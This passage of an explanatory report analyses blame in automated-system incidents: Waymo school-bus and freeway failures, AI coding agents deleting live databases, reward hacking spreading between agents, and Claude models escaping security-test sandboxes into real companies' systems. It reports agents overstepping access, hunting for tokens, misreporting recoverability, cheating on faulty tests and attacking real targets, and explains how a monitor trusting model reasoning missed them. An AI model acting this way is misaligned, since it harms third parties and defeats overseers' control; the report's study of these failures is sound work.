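The software could also have kept checking after the worker replied. The car drove past two extended stop arms at close range, and a better design would have stopped again when it detected either one.

The NTSB notes that remote assistance means providing information or advice, and that a car at this level of automation should handle all the driving itself within its design domain. On that definition, the software made the decision after the worker advised it. Blaming the worker alone would make them another moral crumple zone, even though they probably had less control than the operator in Tempe. Investigators would need evidence about training, workload and error rates to say whether the worker was at fault at all.

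Waymo also had notice of the issue. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how it designs and changes the workers' interface. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the car on East Oltorf Street drove on. More recently, a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance, according to School Bus Fleet.

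Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which shows that the mistake was common and perhaps that the signals were easy to miss across a wide road. This doesn't excuse Waymo, because Texas law required all six vehicles to stop. If the Waymo car had remained stopped, the driver behind it might have done so too, since the car was blocking the lane.

### What "remedied" means

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and repair it free of charge. With ordinary cars, the manufacturer then writes to the owners, waits for them to come in, and sends NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. Much of the effort goes into finding the cars. Waymo owns all of its cars and had updated every affected one by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the recall itself did not change how the cars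 drove.

Koopman counts two failed fixes, and Blad reports that the cars kept passing stopped school buses after a December recall and update. But the recall report describes a single update, which Waymo had installed in November. "Remedied" meant that every affected car had received the update. Waymo wrote that it had validated the update successfully but included no test results in the report.

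The update seems to have helped without solving the problem. Austin's school district counted 19 passes by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week, and 23 by late January. The four additional passes came over roughly six and a half school weeks, excluding holidays, or about 0.6 a week. The numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a complete repair should have brought the rate to zero.

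When failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate. It opened one on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The period after the update was much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could fall there even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

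A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. The later passes could come from the original fault, from another fault that produces the same behaviour, or from wrong answers by remote workers. Only the original fault would mean that the update did not do what Waymo had said it would. But a parent at the bus stop has no reason to care about the cause, and Waymo had assured the district that its updates would improve performance around buses in general.

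Waymo replied to the query that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that is right, it is good evidence that Waymo had largely solved the problem by the spring. Excluding the summer holidays, the period includes about 20 school weeks, and at January's rate Austin alone would have recorded around 12 passes. It would still be unclear why the cars kept carrying passengers during school hours until the spring. The NTSB's investigation is still open. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

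### Construction closures on the freeway

On freeways, too, a problem recurred after a recall, but there a state regulator intervened. When Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems in June 2026, it reported that its cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. It restricted freeway driving and later resumed it. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

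The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said in reply that the events on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

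California removed only the part of the design domain where the failures had occurred, and did so without waiting for a crash. In Texas, Waymo received tickets. Nineteen tickets at $300 each come to $5,700, which is unlikely to change a large company's plans. Federal law covers vehicle safety and leaves driver conduct to the states, so there can be a gap in regulation when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system for automated drivers.

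The attempt to pass the highway patrol also had a precedent. In late 2025, an Austin police lieutenant told KXAN that officers had seen Waymo's cars drive round them and ignore their directions when the traffic light was green. Waymo said at the time that it was making progress on understanding gestures. Waymo knew a year in advance that its cars did not always obey the police, although city streets and freeways pose different problems for the software.

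### Twelve times fewer injury crashes

Waymo has mainly defended itself by citing its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said when he announced the school-bus recall that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If this is accurate, it is a serious argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, because some passengers would travel in human-driven cars instead, and those cars might injure more people.

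An average can hide a bad result in one situation, though. Suppose human drivers injure 120 pedestrians over some distance, two of them beside school buses, and a robotaxi fleet injures ten over the same distance, six of them beside school buses. The fleet injures one-twelfth as many pedestrians overall, but three times as many beside school buses.

Whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers around school buses is disputed. Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. The Austin district sent out more than 6,700 school-bus citations in the first months of the school year, so Waymo's 19 passes were about 0.3 per cent of the total. Waymo's share of Austin's traffic was probably smaller than 0.3 per cent, since its whole national fleet was only about 3,000 cars spread over several cities. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo's cars do worse. A proper comparison needs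 the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA has asked Waymo to provide.

Injury statistics also leave out near misses. By late January, Austin and Atlanta had together counted 32 passes, none of which caused a collision. Even if each pass had carried a 9 per cent chance of hitting a child, the chance of 32 in a row without a collision would have been 0.91³² ≈ 0.05. The true risk must be far lower, since US drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year without hitting millions of children, but 32 passes are too few to show that.

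The record also combines what are in effect different drivers, because the software keeps changing. Koopman reasoned that if the failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the miles driven before then were little evidence of how safe the cars now were around school buses. Waymo's recall report indicates that at least one fault was new. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and a single software release in August made part of that record out of date. Cars that share software also share its faults, which may be why three of them could enter the same construction closure.

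Most importantly, negligence depends on whether Waymo omitted a precaution that was worth its cost. The relevant comparison is therefore between Waymo's cars with the precaution and the same cars without it, not between Waymo's cars and human drivers. A company whose cars are much safer than human drivers can still be negligent if it could cheaply have made them safer and didn't.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is a much better argument than a fleet average because it concerns this particular crash, but it compares only how the two drivers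 react once the child appears. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph before the girl ran out.

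## AI coding agents that damaged live systems, 2025 to 2026

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code, run commands and change databases. It may take dozens of steps between one human instruction and the next. When such an agent destroys a company's data, no agency like the NTSB investigates. Most of the public evidence comes from the customer and the vendor, and each has a stake in how blame is divided.

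Three incidents produced useful first-hand statements. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is the best documented, because the customer published the agent's command and the hosting company described the weakness it then repaired. The Amazon incident of December 2025 has the least documentation of the three, but it led to the clearest argument about user error.

### Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

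In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit. Replit hosts its customers' apps and databases and supplies the agent that writes the code. According to a Fast Company extract in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days when it deleted the app's database of executive contacts. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change anything, and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent then told him, wrongly, that Replit could not restore the database. Lemkin got his data back, as he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces.

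In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, cited four people familiar with the matter who said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" the system ran on. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and did not say what Kiro had done.

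PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence for 24 April 2026:

1. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trials.
2. The agent met a credential that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway.
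3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what he could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the lost data, according to Tom's Hardware.

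| | What the agent did | What access it had | Who granted it | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | Power to change the live database | Replit, through the design of its platform | Separate development and live databases, better rollback, a planning-only mode |
| Amazon | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | A role broader than intended | Amazon's own staff | Compulsory peer review for access to live systems, and other safeguards |
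| PocketOS | Deleted a volume with live data and backups | A token with full power over the customer's Railway account | PocketOS made the token to manage web domains; Railway gave all such tokens full power | A 48-hour delay before deletions become final, and work on narrower tokens |

### What the agents had to go on

For a coding agent, the domain model includes which system it is connected to, whether anyone depends on that system, and what each command will do there. PocketOS's agent seems to have been wrong about what its command would do. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". The volume also served the live system, and by Crane's account nothing in Railway's programming interface (API) warned of this.

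Lemkin's instructions had told the Replit agent about the freeze. But until Replit put live and test data in separate databases, those instructions were the main thing that distinguished the two. The agent said it had reacted to empty query results (Fortune, 2025). Wiping and rebuilding an apparently empty database is often harmless during development but disastrous on live data, so a platform that uses one database for both depends on the agent never confusing them.

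Kiro's reported decision at Amazon to delete an environment and rebuild it fits this pattern. This is a standard way to repair a test system, but it disrupts service when customers are using the system. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether Kiro had any information that this environment was live. In 2026, models entered outside companies' systems during security tests, which raised a similar question about what they had been told of their surroundings.

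### Instructions, permissions and approval

Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents rules. A rule in a prompt is only one part of the model's input, so it makes a forbidden action less likely without preventing it. If the agent lacks permission for an action, the server refuses the request whatever the model produces. Crane also concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and he wants the limits built into the token system and the software that handles deletions.

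Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the protections covered the parts of the product that people click through, while agents tend to use the API.

Agents can also be required to ask for approval before they act. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. But approval works only if the person reads the request. If an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 would destroy something, the user will see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days, after approving some 5,000 harmless ones. That is likely to produce automation complacency. Vendors can reduce it by asking only about irreversible steps and by making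 fewer steps irreversible. Crane adds that the confirmation must be one the agent cannot complete itself, such as a reply to a text message.

### What an agent's confession is worth

The Replit agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had kept believing it, he might have given up on recoverable data. The Stack criticises him for accepting the statement so readily at first. The criticism has some merit, but Replit supplied the agent as the customer's main source of help. A platform should show the available backups on its own screen, so that customers can find them without asking the agent that caused the loss.

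Both agents also produced confessions. Replit's described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and, according to Tom's Hardware, said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored itself 95 out of 100 for the scale of the catastrophe. Crane presents his agent's confession as the agent "on the record". These confessions are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did, because a language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which need not describe the process that produced the command. The Replit agent had also just been wrong about a simple fact of its own platform, so there is little reason to trust its account of its own workings.

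Parts of an agent's confession can still be useful, because investigators can check them. Crane's agent wrote that it had a rule against destructive commands, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had not read Railway's documentation. Investigators could check the first two statements against the prompts, and the third against a record of the files and pages the agent opened.

### Separate test systems and earlier warnings

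PocketOS had a separate environment for trials, and the agent was working in it, but one token opened both environments. A simple test without any AI would have exposed this by creating a token for managing web domains and checking whether Railway refused to let it delete a volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals for this", meaning tests of AI behaviour. Whatever those tests covered, Railway had not closed the gap.

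Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. His staff began separating the databases over the following weekend, which suggests that the precaution was feasible. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. Amazon did not say in its statement whether anyone had tested Kiro's repairs on a copy of the service.

All three vendors could have known of the general danger. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris described how an agent with access to his computer had changed the system until the machine no longer worked. Within days of Lemkin's posts, Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. The Amazon interruption and the PocketOS deletion came five and nine months after the Replit deletion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has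 since catalogued 487 public records of agent-related events. An AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved actual harm. The other 255 were mostly demonstrations and security disclosures, so the percentage does not measure how dangerous agents are in use.

Railway had more specific notice. According to Crane, its customers had for years asked for tokens with narrower permissions, and its documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted the backups. Its website delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, which shows that Railway had already recognised the risk of deleting a volume by mistake.

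### The argument over "user error"

Amazon told the Financial Times that AI tools' involvement was a "coincidence" and that an engineer using any other tool, or working by hand, could have run into the same problem (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Amazon is right that a role with too much access is dangerous whoever uses it. Security engineers have long advised giving each person and program only the access a task requires, and ignoring that advice is careless whether or not an AI is involved.

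The customers made similar mistakes. The Daily WTF criticises Railway for issuing tokens with unrestricted permissions, and PocketOS for storing one in its codebase. The businesses using PocketOS could not trade without their data, but its newest independent backup was three months old. A nightly copy kept with another company would have cost little and limited the loss to a day's data.

A user cannot be blamed for failing to choose an option that the product did not offer. Railway had no narrower token for Crane to create, and by his account it did not warn him what the token could do. Replit had not yet separated development data from live data by default. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Railway was also encouraging customers to connect agents to its service. A company that does this should expect agents to find tokens in files, much as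 Tesla was expected under Florida law to allow for foreseeable misuse.

The strongest evidence against Railway is how easy the precaution was to take. The delay already existed, and Railway extended it to the API within days. The delay also passes the counterfactual test more clearly than any other change. If it had applied for 48 hours, the agent's guess, Cursor's failure to stop it and Crane's stray token would together have caused only a short interruption, and Crane's carelessness about backups would have gone unnoticed.

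The companies that supplied the agent may still be at fault. The agent went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which a careful human contractor would not do. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems, and Crane reports that a member of Cursor's team admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in a related feature. But he does not say whether the guardrails were switched on, so it is hard to tell whether they failed or were off.

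Blaming "user error" protects Kiro's reputation but leaves the fault inside Amazon, because the user was an Amazon engineer using an Amazon tool on an Amazon service, with permissions Amazon had set. Calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence" goes too far if the Financial Times had its facts right. The service would have stayed up if the agent had chosen a less drastic repair with the same role, so its choice was a cause alongside the permissions. The new requirement for peer review implies that one engineer could previously give an agent this access without a colleague's agreement.

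Amazon later came close to conceding the point about design. In March 2026, after the Financial Times linked AI-written code to failures on Amazon's shopping site, the company published a second correction. It said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that Amazon's systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) describes the two corrections as signs of a company "coping" rather than informing. A more important problem than their tone is that they don't say who set the role, what it allowed or what Kiro did with it.

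### The records that would settle it

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes an investigator would need to examine into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task, including unclear requests, malicious text on a web page and more access than the job requires. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

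At PocketOS, the misunderstanding about staging would be a cognitive error, the powerful token a contextual factor, and Cursor's reliance on written rules a system factor. Investigators can use this classification, which doesn't rank the three, to generate hypotheses. Testing each one requires a particular record.

| Records | What they include | What they could settle at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
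| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and files read, the model's written reasoning, commands, times | Why the agent searched for a token, and whether it had any sign that the volume was live |
| System documentation and access | Versions, settings, change logs, a way to rerun the agent | Whether the guardrails were on, and whether a recent update had changed the agent's behaviour |
| Tool information | Permissions, instructions, errors, the tool's state before and after | What the token allowed, and what Railway had told customers about it |

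Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the less sensitive items and want developers to keep the rest for investigators who ask. The model's written reasoning is especially helpful because, unlike a confession, it precedes the action. It is still imperfect, because models sometimes write reasoning that does not reflect how they reached their output.

Investigators may also find that the logs no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years after detecting a breach of its rules, and that some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. The Financial Times reported the December interruption about two months after it happened. With a 30-day limit, the most useful evidence would have been deleted before any outsider knew there was something to investigate. Longer storage increases the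 risk to privacy, because logs can contain customers' names, passwords and business plans. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer where agents handle money or user accounts, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### Finding the responsible step automatically

A log can run to more than a hundred steps and may include the work of several agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the fault in such logs on their own. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and people designed one, Magentic-One, by hand. The tasks were questions that required searching the web, working with files and calculating.

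The target is the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define with a version of the counterfactual test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their judgements before discussing them. They did not rerun the systems, so the answers treated as correct are expert opinions about what would have happened.

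Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with the model GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it repeatedly split the log in half and chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent, and reading step by step was best for identifying the step where the mistake occurred, at 14.2 per cent. The whole log shows more clearly which agent did what, but its length makes a particular line harder for the model to find.

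Newer methods reconstruct how information passed from step to step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces a wrong answer back to the steps that supplied the information behind it, checks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and then uses a model to judge which repair would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on another model's internal signals as that model processes the log.

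| Method | Algorithm-built teams: agent (%) | Algorithm-built teams: step (%) | Hand-built team: agent (%) | Hand-built team: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, 2025 | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step, 2025 | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving the log, 2025 | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
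| Jin and colleagues | | 45.4 | | 33.3 |

The 2025 figures come from runs in which the model was not given the correct answer to the task. *DeFA* (2026) has the best result across all 184 failures, identifying the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 52.7 per cent. Its step accuracy fell to 17.2 per cent on logs of 33 steps or more, which are the logs people most need help with.

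Results vary widely on other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues found the right step in 91.4 per cent of cases on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but they had trained their network on other examples from it, and a random guess would have been right about a quarter of the time. On the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the same approach scored only 27 to 36 per cent. These tools can suggest where an engineer should look first, but they are too unreliable to use for deciding who pays for the damage.

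Even a more accurate version of the method could only choose among steps in the log. At PocketOS, the destructive step is easy to find because a single request deleted the volume. The earliest-error rule might pick the agent's earlier decision to delete something. It could never identify Railway's choice to give every token full permissions, because Railway made that choice before the run. An engineer repairing an agent may need to know only the step, but anyone assigning fault also has to look outside the log.

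Attributing a failure to a single cause is also a convention. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to contribute to one failure and scores the explanation and proposed correction for each, which is closer to how accident investigators work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Naming one agent can mislead even when the log is complete and the answer is technically correct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by writing code that produced the test's wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the faulty test or accept the failure.

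Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when they were given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated.

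Suppose a company finds faulty code from a team of four such agents, and the log shows that agent A cheated first and the others followed. The earliest-error rule points to A. But if A had not been there, the chance that at least one of the other three would have cheated in the first round is about

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70,

assuming that they act independently. All four are copies of the same model, so replacing A with another copy changes nothing. The person who wrote the sentence about acceptance, or who left the faulty test in place, made a decision that affected every agent at once. Neither of them appears in the log as an agent that made a mistake.

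A rejected cheat can still lead other agents to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the rejected code in the record. A company could therefore have a reviewer that catches almost every cheat and still let cheating spread, because it left the rejected code where other agents could read it. Warnings helped more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A message from an honest agent that named the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted.

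Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is uncertain how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

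The model still matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it was shown the same accepted cheat. A company that chose a more easily influenced model after seeing such results would share the fault with whoever wrote the instructions. To separate these causes, an investigator would need each agent's log, the shared record and the common instructions, and would have to rerun the team, changing one cause at a time.

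## AI models that broke into real systems during security tests, 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text called the flag. The targets are fictional, and the test usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In 2026, models from several companies went beyond their test environments and entered the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

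On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox during a security test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This news led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three break-ins (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, Anthropic reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, along with a much fuller analysis of the first three.

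### Four break-ins from one partner's tests

The testing company Irregular built all four exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Anthropic did not specify in the prompts which systems were in scope. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
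|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run with the most aggressive actions, the company's system stopped responding |
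| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It stopped after recognising a real company's name |

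Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. None of the victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

### How Anthropic tested its own explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as simulated. By September, it had decided that it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

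The company first widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company then examined the first three in depth by reading the models' actions and reasoning, interrupting the transcripts to ask the models questions, and using tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. It also applied the counterfactual test by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from the edited point.

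| Change to the transcript | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns instead of 11, but went ahead about as often as before |
| A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
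| A reminder of which systems were in scope | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| A record showing that the company was years old | Opus 4.7 | Almost no change |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Contact with the company fell from 69 to 23 per cent of reruns, and most of the rest only read data |
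| Permission to end the task without penalty | Internal research model | It gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone |

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence but discounted it in context. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on (biased reasoning) and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task (recklessness).

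It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Whether Mythos 5 was candid about its situation is less clear. The model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told they were private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. The tools for reading its internal activity sometimes indicated that it represented the internet as real while its written reasoning called the internet simulated. Anthropic regards those readings as inconclusive, partly because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

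The reruns also changed the meaning of the one apparently good outcome. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that its newest model stopped by itself. When it replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

If the decisions were closely linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, the model might have continued indefinitely.

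### A false statement in the prompt

People gave the models an inaccurate domain model at the start. Anthropic told them the internet was unavailable, but Irregular's environment gave them access to it. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not say what each had agreed to do. Role responsibility is therefore unsettled, because it depends on whether Irregular had agreed to seal the environment or Anthropic had wrongly assumed that it would.

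The prompt made the mistake more dangerous by stating that there was no internet access. A model that then reached a website had reason to conclude that the site was fake, rather than that the prompt was wrong. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied when the sandbox failed to block access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions and to list what is in scope. A quick search for the fictional company's name might also have prevented the break-in at the real company.

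Training may have contributed to the same error. Many of Claude's training environments are simulated, so Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, which would have made the habit easy to overlook.

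The false prompt only partly explains what happened. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and almost never questioned this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

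### Runs that nobody was watching

Anyone monitoring Mythos 5 would have had hours to intervene, compared with the fraction of a second the operator in Tempe had between the alarm and the impact. The model reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the first malicious package at around its 1,400th. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, after the runs had ended.

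The January run is the most awkward for Anthropic. The model tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model then got out through the same open connection that the internal research model later used. Someone reading the transcript at the time could have found both problems before the later incident, but Anthropic did not find the transcript until August.

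Better monitoring can still fail if it relies on the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tried one of its existing after-the-fact monitors, itself a Claude model, on the three main incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the claim in the written reasoning that the targets were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model eventually acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. Running such a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would be sensible.

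Anthropic has since installed a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents.

### An untested test environment

Nobody had adequately checked the environment Anthropic used to test its models. Anthropic accepts that testing every possible route to the internet beforehand would have exposed the misconfiguration. A rehearsal lasting more than a day would have revealed that one target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Partners must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.

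The company had also never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The large difference between the models is more informative than the rates themselves, which probably overstate the danger in ordinary use because the program running the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The test is also a simulation, so a model that calls it one is correct.

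### What Anthropic knew beforehand

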